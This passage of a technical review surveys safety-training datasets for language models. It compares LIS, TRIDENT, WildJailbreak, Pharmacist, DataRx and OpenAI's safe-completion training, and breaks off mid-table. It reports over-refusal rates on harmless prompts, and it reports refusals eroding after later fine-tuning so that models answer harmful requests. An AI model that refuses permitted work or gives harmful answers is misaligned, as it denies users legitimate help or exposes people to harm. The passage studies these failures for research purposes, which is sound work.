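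The harmless examples also changed how the model handled attacks. About 65% of the answers in the over-refusal half end by expressing hope that the reply helps. The model trained on both halves ended 20% of its safe answers to one set of attacks this way, while the model trained only on safety data never did. Training on both halves had apparently taught the model to look for a part of the request it could help with, even in an attack.

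The model's training on harmless prompts carried over better to some harmless prompts than to others. A model trained on 1,200 examples of each kind over-refused 1.4% of the time on new prompts made by the same rewriting process, but LIS produced an average over-refusal rate of 27.7% on the five public tests.

### Whether less is safer

Li and colleagues compared LIS with the full TRIDENT sets, with WildJailbreak and with random subsets the size of LIS. They fine-tuned the same Llama model and a newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, on each:

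| Training data | Llama: safety | Llama: harmless | Llama: combined | Qwen: safety | Qwen: harmless | Qwen: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% | 82.3 | 90.3% | 84.1% | 87.1 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 at random | 97.7% | 48.0% | 64.3 | 94.9% | 64.6% | 76.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 98.0% | 50.8% | 67.0 | 97.3% | 59.7% | 74.0 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all | 97.5% | 49.3% | 65.5 | 96.1% | 62.6% | 75.8 |
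| WildJailbreak, 2,400 at random | 82.3% | 63.2% | 71.5 | 89.8% | 66.8% | 76.6 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 89.3% | 71.5% | 79.4 | 89.9% | 71.5% | 79.7 |

LIS has the best combined score on both models, but training on it led to a higher average unsafe rate than training on all of TRIDENT-Edge (4.4% versus 2.0% on Llama, and 9.7% versus 2.8% on Qwen). The name "Less is Safer" is therefore wrong if "safer" means fewer harmful answers.

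Training on less of the same data didn't make models safer either. Llama was slightly safer when trained on all of TRIDENT-Edge than on a random subset of it, and Qwen was 2.3 points safer. Llama was also seven points safer when trained on all of WildJailbreak than on 2,400 examples from it. The TRIDENT results do support the more modest claim that a couple of thousand harmful prompts provide most of the safety available from a much larger set. Bianchi and colleagues found much the same in 2023.

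The random TRIDENT subsets are the same size as LIS, but they contain 2,400 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, while LIS has 1,200 of each. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of selecting prompts by features from the effect of adding harmless examples.

The team trained one model on only the safety half of LIS, which is 2,400 prompts that the feature method chose from TRIDENT-Edge, and another on a random subset of TRIDENT-Edge. The two training sets differ only in how the prompts were selected. On Llama, choosing prompts by the feature method instead of at random raised safety from 97.7% to 97.9% but lowered correct handling of harmless prompts from 48.0% to 43.5%. The selected prompts did four points worse than the random ones on the team's own combined score. The advantage of LIS over the TRIDENT subsets on Llama therefore comes from its harmless half.

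How much training time LIS saves is also unclear. Li and colleagues report 0.99 GPU-hours for LIS and 289.2 for WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak figure covers its original recipe, which starts from a base model and includes a large amount of general data, while the LIS figure leaves out the Alpaca training that came before it. Training on 2,400 examples certainly takes less compute than training on 262,000, but not necessarily almost 300 times less.

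### Whether feature coverage explains the gains

Another experiment gives stronger support to the selection method. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core in five ways and fine-tuned the Llama model on each set. No set had harmless prompts. K-means, one of the five, groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and picks from each group. These are the unsafe rates:

| Selection | HarmEval | S-Eval, direct | SALAD-Bench, direct | S-Eval, attacks | SALAD-Bench, attacks | Jailbreak-Distillation |
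|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 24.3% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| Fewest new features | 2.0% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 26.4% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| K-means | 1.6% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| Most new features | 5.8% | 9.3% | 4.4% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 17.4% |
| Most new features per word | 0.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 17.3% | 10.0% | 16.8% |

Choosing prompts by how many new features they added per word did best on five of the six tests and halved the rate of unsafe responses to SALAD-Bench's attacks. Ignoring length when choosing prompts helped against attacks but made the model worse on direct requests, which fits the team's worry about long prompts.

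The set deliberately chosen for poor coverage did better than the random set on three of the six tests, and their averages are almost identical (13.2% and 13.1%). If coverage were the cause, the poor-coverage set should have done clearly worse. Li and colleagues treat its result as support for their explanation, but it is bad only in comparison with their own method. The per-word rule also favours short prompts that state a harmful purpose plainly, and these may be good training examples for reasons unrelated to coverage. The team didn't test a set of the shortest prompts, which would be a simple control.

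The size of the gain also depends on the training settings. This experiment used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times lower than the main comparison did. Li and colleagues chose it after trying 108 combinations of settings on S-Eval and SALAD-Bench, partly because it made differences between datasets easy to see. All five selections used the same settings, so the ranking may be fair. But in the main comparison, training on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Core examples brought the unsafe rate on SALAD-Bench's attacks down to 2.5%, a quarter of the lowest rate in this table. Selection seems to matter only when training is light, much as topic-balanced sampling stopped helping Pham and colleagues once they had enough examples.

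The choice of features to cover also matters surprisingly little. In one variant, the team used only features that a language model had labelled as safety-related. Average safety on Llama stayed at 95.6%, but correct handling of harmless prompts fell from 72.3% to 60.9%. In another, they trained the autoencoder further on safety text and repeated the process. The new set shared only 914 of its 2,400 examples with LIS, yet the combined score was three points lower on Llama and one point higher on Qwen. Many different selections may cover the important harms equally well, or the exact selection may not be very important.

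Feature coverage also depends on the autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. A dataset that covers 90% of one autoencoder's safety features might therefore cover a different share of another's. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage by features, so its claim that features measure coverage exactly, while clusters of embeddings only approximate it, is true by definition. The claim doesn't show that features are a better guide to what a model needs to learn.

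*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, applies the idea more directly, using features to find gaps in a safety dataset and then generating examples to fill them. The method first lists the safety-related features that no prompt in a sample of WildJailbreak activates. A language model then writes direct and adversarial prompts from each missing feature's description, and the method keeps only the prompts that activate that feature.

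The new prompts covered 99.74% of the target features, far more than random synthetic prompts or the same number of WildJailbreak examples did. The method discards any prompt that misses its target, so high coverage is expected, and the effect on behaviour is more informative. With 8,000 ordinary WildJailbreak examples, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 22.0% of harmful prompts and refused 34.5% of harmless ones, for an average accuracy of 71.75%. With 120,000 examples, average accuracy was 78.75%. Replacing half of the 8,000 examples with feature-driven ones brought accuracy close to that level.

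This is better evidence for feature coverage than LIS provides, because the safety data included both harmful and harmless prompts throughout, but it covers only one model and one family of test prompts. The ordinary results also vary without a clear trend, since accuracy was lower with 40,000 examples (70.25%) than with 8,000.

### How the choice of tests changes the ranking

LIS beats WildJailbreak on the combined score by 2.9 points on Llama and 7.4 on Qwen. WildJailbreak has harmless prompts of its own, so this is a fairer contest than the one with TRIDENT. But the two datasets fail on very different harmless prompts:

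| Over-refusal test | Llama: LIS | Llama: WildJailbreak | Qwen: LIS | Qwen: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 34.8% | 6.4% | 18.8% | 6.0% |
| OKTest | 13.7% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| PHTest | 27.7% | 33.0% | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| EvoRefuse | 51.9% | 47.9% | 33.5% | 48.5% |
| FalseReject | 10.5% | 48.7% | 8.9% | 56.3% |

On XSTest, the Llama model trained on LIS refused more than five times as many harmless prompts as the one trained on WildJailbreak. On FalseReject, which tests harder and more ambiguous requests, the result was almost reversed. Each test counts for a fifth of the average. Without FalseReject, WildJailbreak would lead on Llama by 82.4 to 79.5, while LIS would still lead on Qwen by 86.1 to 83.8.

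Each dataset does best on the test it most resembles. Jiang and colleagues based many of WildJailbreak's direct harmless prompts on XSTest's categories. Li and colleagues adapted their rewriting process from the one used to make FalseReject, and their target answers suit FalseReject's scoring, which accepts partial help. In one FalseReject prompt, a user making a documentary asks where to hide tracking devices in an apartment complex. The LIS model suggested interviews and public records and declined to explain how to place the devices. The judge still counted this as a correct response to a harmless prompt.

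WildJailbreak was also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues trained on it without the general data in its original recipe. A fairer comparison would add the same general data to both datasets and report the results of each over-refusal test separately. Developers could then give the most weight to the tests that resemble their users' requests.

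## Which safety data survives later fine-tuning

Most of the experiments so far tested a model right after its safety training. But other people often train the model further, for example to adapt it to a company's documents. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. In one experiment described below, training on 16,000 summaries of everyday chats raised a model's unsafe rate from 3% to 30%. A developer who expects later fine-tuning therefore needs to know both how safe the model is at first and how much of that safety will remain.

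### Safety data that resembles the later task

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of safety data lasts longer when the data differs from the later task data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the team built its own safe models. They trained the main one from the base version of Llama 2 7B, using 52,000 general conversations and up to 7,774 safety examples. The safety examples paired prompts from BeaverTails with answers generated by Meta's safety-trained Llama 2 chat model.

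To measure similarity, the team ran each example through a model with no safety training and recorded its internal activations at the last token of the answer. This gives a vector $f(z)$ for each safety example $z$. Its similarity to a task with examples $t_1, \dots, t_m$ is the average cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(f(z), f(t_i)\big).$$

The team ranked the safety examples by this score and trained separate models on the most similar, the least similar and a random selection. They then fine-tuned each model on a harmless task, either Alpaca's general instructions or the chat summaries. These are the unsafe rates for Llama 2 7B:

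| Safety data | Before later fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
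| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Models with the same amount of safety data were about equally safe at first, so an ordinary safety test would not have shown a difference. After the later fine-tuning, models trained on the least similar safety data had unsafe rates three to seven points lower than those trained on the most similar. A single gap of that size could be chance, but the least similar data did better in all 18 such comparisons on harmless tasks, across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

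Using all 7,774 safety examples protected both Llama models better than any subset did, so a developer who discards the examples that resemble the later task will probably lose more protection than they gain. Choosing dissimilar examples is useful mainly when something else limits the size of the set.

The abstract reports a reduction of up to 10.33 points. One comparison with a gap of that size is Llama 2 13B after fine-tuning on the chat summaries, where the unsafe rate was 80.3% with the most similar data and 70.0% with the least similar. The 13B models trained on the most similar data were already about six points less safe before this fine-tuning, so more than half of the gap may be unrelated to durability. Both Gemma models were also less safe at the start with the most similar data.

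One possible reason is that the most similar group contains fewer refusals. Some BeaverTails prompts are mild enough for a chat model to answer normally, and a normal answer looks more like Alpaca's data than a refusal does. The least similar data might then work better simply because it has more refusals, which Pham and colleagues found to be the most useful type of safety example. Counting the refusals in each group would be an easy check.

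The absolute rates also need some caution because Hsiung and colleagues relied on an automatic judge throughout. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models that produce incoherent answers, which automatic judges score unreliably.

### Whether overlap explains the damage

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data similar to the safety data activates the same pathways in the model. Fine-tuning would then concentrate its changes on the weights that produce safe behaviour and overwrite them.

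To test this, they tracked the unsafe rate while training three models on deliberately harmful examples. At the last checkpoint they report, the rate was 82.0% for the model with the most similar safety data and 79.0% for the one with the least similar. At an earlier checkpoint, the model with random safety data had a slightly higher unsafe rate than the other two. These small differences only weakly support the explanation, especially because the later training data was harmful. The unsafe rate also can't show which weights changed.

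*DataShield* (2026) compared internal activations before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning, the models still separated harmful prompts clearly from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply. Later training may therefore weaken the connection between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving the recognition largely intact, although some overwriting could still be involved.

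*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that models tended to forget the same safety examples whichever task they were later fine-tuned on. If some examples are easily forgotten whatever the task, their similarity to a particular task can't fully explain why. The experiments included some harmful data, though, so the pattern may differ when all the fine-tuning data is harmless.

### Pharmacist: selecting examples before the later task is known

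The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't predict what others will train it on. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to select durable safety data without knowing the later training data.

Their method gives every safety example an adjustable weight and simulates what might happen later. It trains the model briefly on the weighted examples, moves it a small step towards giving harmful answers, and checks how well it still predicts safe answers to 200 prompts. It then adjusts the weights $w$ to solve

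$$\min_w \; f\big(\theta_w - \alpha \nabla h(\theta_w)\big),$$

where $\theta_w$ is the model after training on the weighted examples, $h$ is its loss on harmful answers, $f$ is its loss on safe ones and $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step. An example gets a high weight if training on it keeps safe answers probable even after that step. The developer then trains a model only on the examples with the highest weights.

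Liu and colleagues used this to pick 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples and 2,500 of 5,018 examples from a dataset of refusals. They trained Llama 2 7B on each selection, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One of the methods they compared was the least-similar selection proposed by Hsiung and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2025. With no harmful data in the later training, the unsafe rates were:

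| Selection | From BeaverTails | From the refusal dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 57.5% | 2.3% |
| Random | 59.7% | 3.4% |
| Least similar to the task | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Pharmacist | 55.7% | 2.2% |

The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of examples within it. Even the worst selection from the refusal dataset left the model much safer than the best selection from BeaverTails.

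Choosing the least similar examples was much worse than choosing at random from BeaverTails. It was also more than 13 points worse on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B when 10% of the later data was harmful. Answer quality may explain why this result conflicts with that of Hsiung and colleagues. They had a safety-trained model write every answer, while Liu and colleagues apparently used the dataset's own answers, some of which are poor. The examples least similar to mathematics solutions could include some of the worst answers. Whatever the reason, choosing the least similar examples isn't reliable for an unfiltered dataset.

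Pharmacist's advantage over random selection is fairly small and depends on its settings. With 10% harmful data in the later training and $\alpha = 0.1$, it scored 61.3%, compared with 65.1% for random selection (lower is better). The advantage disappeared at the nearest values the team tried, 0.01 and 0.5, which gave 65.6% and 65.9%. This irregular pattern suggests that the result at 0.1 is partly due to chance.

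Averaged over three models, training on every example was slightly safer than using Pharmacist's selection (59.0% versus 60.0%). The method's main benefit is achieving nearly the same result with less than half the data. Selecting the examples took 3.9 hours and saved about 1.7 hours of safety training per model, so it saves time overall only if a developer reuses the selection for at least three models.

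The comparisons between methods give only the unsafe rate after the later fine-tuning, so a lower rate could mean that the model started out safer. But a separate plot shows the rate rising more slowly with Pharmacist's data than with random data. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hsiung and colleagues measured over-refusal, so it is unknown whether more durable safety data also makes a model refuse more harmless requests.

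### DataRx: choosing examples for what a model lacks

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can't change the model's original safety data, but it can mix new safety examples into its own task data. *DataRx* chooses these examples by comparing the model's current answers with the safe answers in a dataset.

It first needs a measure of how strongly an answer refuses. The researchers took 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 with compliant answers, and averaged the model's internal activations for each set. An answer's refusal score is its cosine similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average compliant answer, averaged over all layers of the model. If $R$ is this score, the value of a safety example is

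$$R(\text{dataset's answer}) - R(\text{model's own answer}).$$

For example, on a prompt about how to deface Mount Rushmore, the model gave a partly harmful answer that scored −0.10, while the dataset's refusal scored 0.14. The difference of 0.24 puts this example near the top of the ranking. On a prompt about how to rob the Louvre, both answers were refusals and the difference was −0.02, so the example would teach the model little. On a third prompt, about slipping an insect into someone's food, the model refused but the dataset's supposedly safe answer didn't. The difference was −0.27, so training on this example could do harm.

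The researchers fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medicine, code and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. These are the average unsafe rates over the seven tasks:

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by topic | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
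| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by topic | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding 1% of random BeaverTails data almost tripled Llama's unsafe rate compared with adding none. With Aegis, another public safety dataset, even random examples helped all three models.

Much of DataRx's advantage over random BeaverTails examples probably comes from using only refusals. Pham and colleagues' topic-balanced method also uses only refusals, and it accounts for about 70% of the improvement on Llama and Qwen. Comparing the dataset's answer with the model's own answer also seems to help. In a separate test on Llama with 100 BeaverTails examples, ranking by the dataset's answer alone gave an unsafe rate of 6.7%, while ranking by the difference between the two answers gave 3.2%.

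Unsafe rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the task. With Aegis examples chosen by DataRx, Mistral's unsafe rate was between 3% and 25% after fine-tuning on five of the tasks, but 68% after code and 63% after translation. Code and translation were also the worst tasks for Llama and Qwen. A safety mix that works for a mathematics tutor may therefore do little for a coding assistant.

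### When more safety data makes things worse

*DataRx* also varied the proportion of safety data in the GSM8K training mix and measured over-refusal on XSTest. Changes that lowered the unsafe rate generally raised over-refusal, much as in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues.

Adding more safety data didn't always lower the unsafe rate. With random BeaverTails examples, the models became less safe as the proportion of those examples rose, as one would expect if many of the answers are bad. Selecting examples with DataRx reduced this effect. With Aegis, adding more examples sometimes undid part of the early safety gain.

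The researchers suggest that the Aegis examples cover too few kinds of risk, so the model overfits to them. They didn't test this. For the examples that DataRx selects, a simpler explanation may be that larger sets include weaker examples, because the method takes the highest-scoring ones first. Comparing a larger set with extra training on the original small set would help separate the two explanations.

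The sweep covers only one task, so it can't show which proportion would suit other developers. It does mean developers should test several proportions for both error rates and not assume that more refusals are harmless.

### Some harm topics lose more protection than others

Later fine-tuning weakens safety more on some harm topics than on others. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that models fine-tuned on harmless data were consistently more vulnerable to prompts about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, and suggested that the original safety data may have covered topics unevenly.

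Park and colleagues later found that these four topics have little or no harm signal of their own inside a model. These topics may be more fragile because they depend almost entirely on the shared signal, but the two studies used different models and nobody has tested the connection.

In response to the 2023 result, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called DirectHarm4. It covers the four harm topics, out of about ten considered, that most easily drew harmful answers from fine-tuned models: malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. Each topic has 100 plainly worded requests.

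Fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate more on DirectHarm4, the new test, than on AdvBench, an older test that covers a broad range of harms. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 2 7B Chat's unsafe rate rose from 2.75% to 11% on DirectHarm4, but only from 0.19% to 0.26% on AdvBench. After fine-tuning on a large set of general reasoning examples, the rates were 36.25% on DirectHarm4 and 2.12% on AdvBench.

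Lyu and colleagues chose the topics because models failed on them, so DirectHarm4 overstates how much protection an average topic loses. They also don't report separate rates for each topic or how those rates changed during training. The results show that some topics lose more protection than others, but not whether they lose it sooner.

A newer study does give results by topic, though for a guard model, which flags harmful content instead of answering requests. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports how often the WildGuard classifier missed harmful content before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The overall rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, and 14 of the 22 topics got worse:

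| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Sexual content | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Illegal goods and services | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Privacy | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Non-violent crimes | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Malware had the worst result, as in the earlier work on chat models. But judging by the percentages, each topic probably had only about 10 to 16 prompts, so the rise for malware could be just three more missed prompts. The ranking of the other topics is even less certain.

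Some damage from fine-tuning falls outside the usual harm topics. After fine-tuning on empathetic conversations or customer support, models in *Privacy Collapse* (2026) scored 19% to 20% lower on a test of whether a model shares personal information only where appropriate. Their scores on AgentHarm, which covers 11 categories of openly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. Breaking the AgentHarm results down by topic would probably not have revealed the problem, because a model can leak private information while doing a task for a user who means no harm.

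## Safe-completion training: sorting prompts by how much help is safe

When a model leaks personal information during an innocent task, the harm is in its answer, and the prompt gave it no reason to refuse. Most safety data is poorly suited to teaching a model to avoid such harm, because it divides prompts into ones to refuse and ones to answer. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in WildJailbreak, help a model judge more accurately which to refuse, but they still leave it only two options. STAR-1 left out borderline prompts.

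In August 2025, OpenAI published safe-completion training, a method based on how much help is safe (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). It scores the model's answer against a written policy and gives dual-use prompts their own kind of answer, between full help and refusal. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.

### Why two labels aren't enough

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. A car owner, a crime novelist and a thief could all ask this in the same words. Here are three invented answers:

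| Kind of answer | Content |
|---|---|
| Full help | What equipment to buy, where to stand and how to start the car |
| Limited help | Thieves can relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside, so keep the key in a pouch that blocks signals |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | A polite refusal to describe theft methods, and an offer to go through ways of protecting a car |

A dataset with two labels has to pair a question about car thieves' tactics with either full help, which is useful to a thief, or a refusal, which tells a novelist nothing. Limited help gives a car owner or a novelist most of what they need and tells a thief little that isn't already common knowledge. OpenAI's revised policy on crime allows only this limited help, in the form of a broad overview of commonly known methods.

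The earlier policy required models to refuse any request for advice on wrongdoing, and any prompt that too closely resembled one. Under the revised policy, the response depends on whether an answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or private data.

A model that decides from the prompt alone whether to comply may also treat the same request differently depending on its wording. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same figures for igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, supplied the figures when the prompt read like an engineering exercise but refused when the prompt began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" (a pyrogen is a material used in fireworks).

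GPT-5 withheld the figures even in its answer to the first version. It pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post about the same work, describes a flat refusal as unhelpful to someone who really is fixing a fireworks display. GPT-5's answer is more helpful than a refusal, but this user would still have to find the numbers elsewhere.

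### Training on policies, then on a combined reward

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about written safety policies before answering. Each safety prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a policy that defines a safe answer.

To make the SFT data, the developers attach the policy to prompts and instruct a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answers, and a judge model that also has the policy filters out unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompts alone, so it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it from memory.

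Deliberative alignment had the reasoning model either comply or refuse, while safe-completion training gives the model three options. It answers directly if the request is harmless, gives high-level guidance if the content is restricted but not forbidden, and refuses with a brief reason and alternatives if it can't safely help even in part.

In one of the SFT examples, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The answer declines to help, explains that this is theft, mentions the possible consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. For the similar shoplifting question in OpenAI's 2024 post, the ideal answer was a bare refusal.

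The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For answer $i$, one score $s_i$ measures safety and another, $h_i$, measures helpfulness. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

An answer that fully complies with the policy gets $s_i = 1$, one with a severe or definite violation gets $s_i = 0$, and one with a borderline, minor violation gets a value in between. An answer can get a high $h_i$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving clear reasons and useful alternatives.

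With invented scores, five answers to the car question might earn these rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview that also names the equipment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Overview with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | **0.70** |
| Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

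Here, training favours the overview with protective advice. If the user had said they wanted to steal a neighbour's car, the policy would require refusing even the high-level information it normally allows. Both overviews should then score close to zero for safety, so the best answer would be a refusal that offers an alternative. A bare refusal gets a low reward in either case.

The formula is less strict than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy. A slightly unsafe answer can get a higher reward than a safe one if it is sufficiently more helpful. For example, if the overview that names the equipment had a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.72, higher than that of the fully compliant overview. The method therefore depends on a safety score that falls steeply where even a small violation is dangerous.

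### What the controlled experiment found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data the same. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

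The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT conversations, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled the prompts as harmless, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and scored the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The safe-completion models compared with the refusal-trained ones as follows:

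| Prompts | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety | GPT-5 against o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Over 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The safe-completion models' unsafe answers were also less harmful, in both comparisons and for all three kinds of prompt. On harmless and dual-use prompts, the failures shifted from moderate harm towards low or negligible harm. On malicious prompts, a smaller share of the failures were highly harmful and a larger share were mildly harmful. Yuan and colleagues report a similar shift when they count failures as a share of all answers, which suggests that the improvement isn't only the result of extra mild failures lowering the average severity.

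The reward scheme may explain this pattern, because a response with a mild violation can still get some reward while one with a severe violation gets none. It may also explain why the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably minor.

The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain a point or more just by refusing more constructively. A refusal-trained model that had learned to give reasons and suggestions would probably have scored much closer to the safe-completion model, but the experiment didn't include one.

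Human reviewers gave a useful second opinion. The automatic judge applied OpenAI's content policies, which could favour a model trained to follow them closely, but the reviewers used their own judgement. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit topics, with three to five reviewers for each set of comparisons:

| | Refusal-trained version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
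| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Clearly unsafe ratings fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

### What the training method can explain

The controlled pair is good evidence that safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, reduced the severity of failures and increased helpfulness. It doesn't show that the method produced GPT-5's 10-point safety gain on malicious prompts, because the pair had no such gain. GPT-5 also has a different architecture and training data, and greater general ability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe completion better. This is plausible, but testing it would require a refusal-trained version of GPT-5.

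The results on biology have the same limitation. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The training method can account for some of the difference in severity, but the difference in safety may come from other differences between the two models.

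The controlled experiment also doesn't show which part of the method mattered, because the two versions differed in both their SFT answers and their rewards. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many training prompts were dual-use, and they don't test a version trained without them. A developer can conclude that the method as a whole helped with dual-use prompts, but can't tell how many such prompts a safety dataset needs.

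### OpenSafeIntent: the same task with different intent

The harmless, dual-use and malicious prompts from ChatGPT differ in subject and difficulty as well as intent, so a model that handles the three groups differently may be responding to any of these differences. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a test that keeps the task fixed and changes only the intent.

The test has 115 sets of seven prompts, or 805 in total. Each set has a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. In an invented example, a user might ask how to recover their own email account (harmless), how to get into an account whose owner they don't name (dual-use), or how to read an ex-partner's email (malicious). The real sets cover seven kinds of harm and six kinds of task, such as explanation, planning and troubleshooting.

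GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, mostly from topics in PKU-SafeRLHF, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions matched in everything but intent. Four students then reviewed the sets and, on average, judged 97.8% of the dual-use prompts valid.

Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models and scored safety in two ways. Mean safety is the share of individual answers that are safe. Triplet safety is the share of sets in which the answers to all three versions of a task are safe. Suppose two models each give three unsafe answers across three sets, or nine prompts. The first model's unsafe answers are all to versions of one task, while the second's are to the dual-use version of each task. Both have a mean safety of 67%, but the first has a triplet safety of 67% and the second has 0%.

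Something similar happened with real models. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had comparable mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety. Tasks that asked for a plan or procedure had the highest triplet safety, while explanation and troubleshooting tasks scored much lower. A developer who checks only requests for step-by-step instructions could therefore miss many failures.

*OpenSafeIntent* also has a utility score that multiplies safety by helpfulness, much like OpenAI's reward, except that safety is either 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility, at 0.56, compared with 0.42 across all models. An average of 1 isn't realistic, because a third of the prompts are malicious and allow little useful help. On dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average was 0.48.

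Models lost utility on dual-use prompts mainly by giving unsafe answers. When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. So in principle, models could become much safer on these prompts without becoming much less helpful.

Answers to dual-use prompts also varied with the wording. When the same request was phrased five ways, models answered all five versions safely in 53% of cases, answered all five unsafely in 21%, and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers in 25%. o3's inconsistency over fireworks therefore seems to be a common problem. Some of the variation may be chance, because many of the models ran at settings that can give different answers to an identical prompt. Repeating each prompt several times would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

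### General answers can still be unsafe

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Averaged across models, the results were:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
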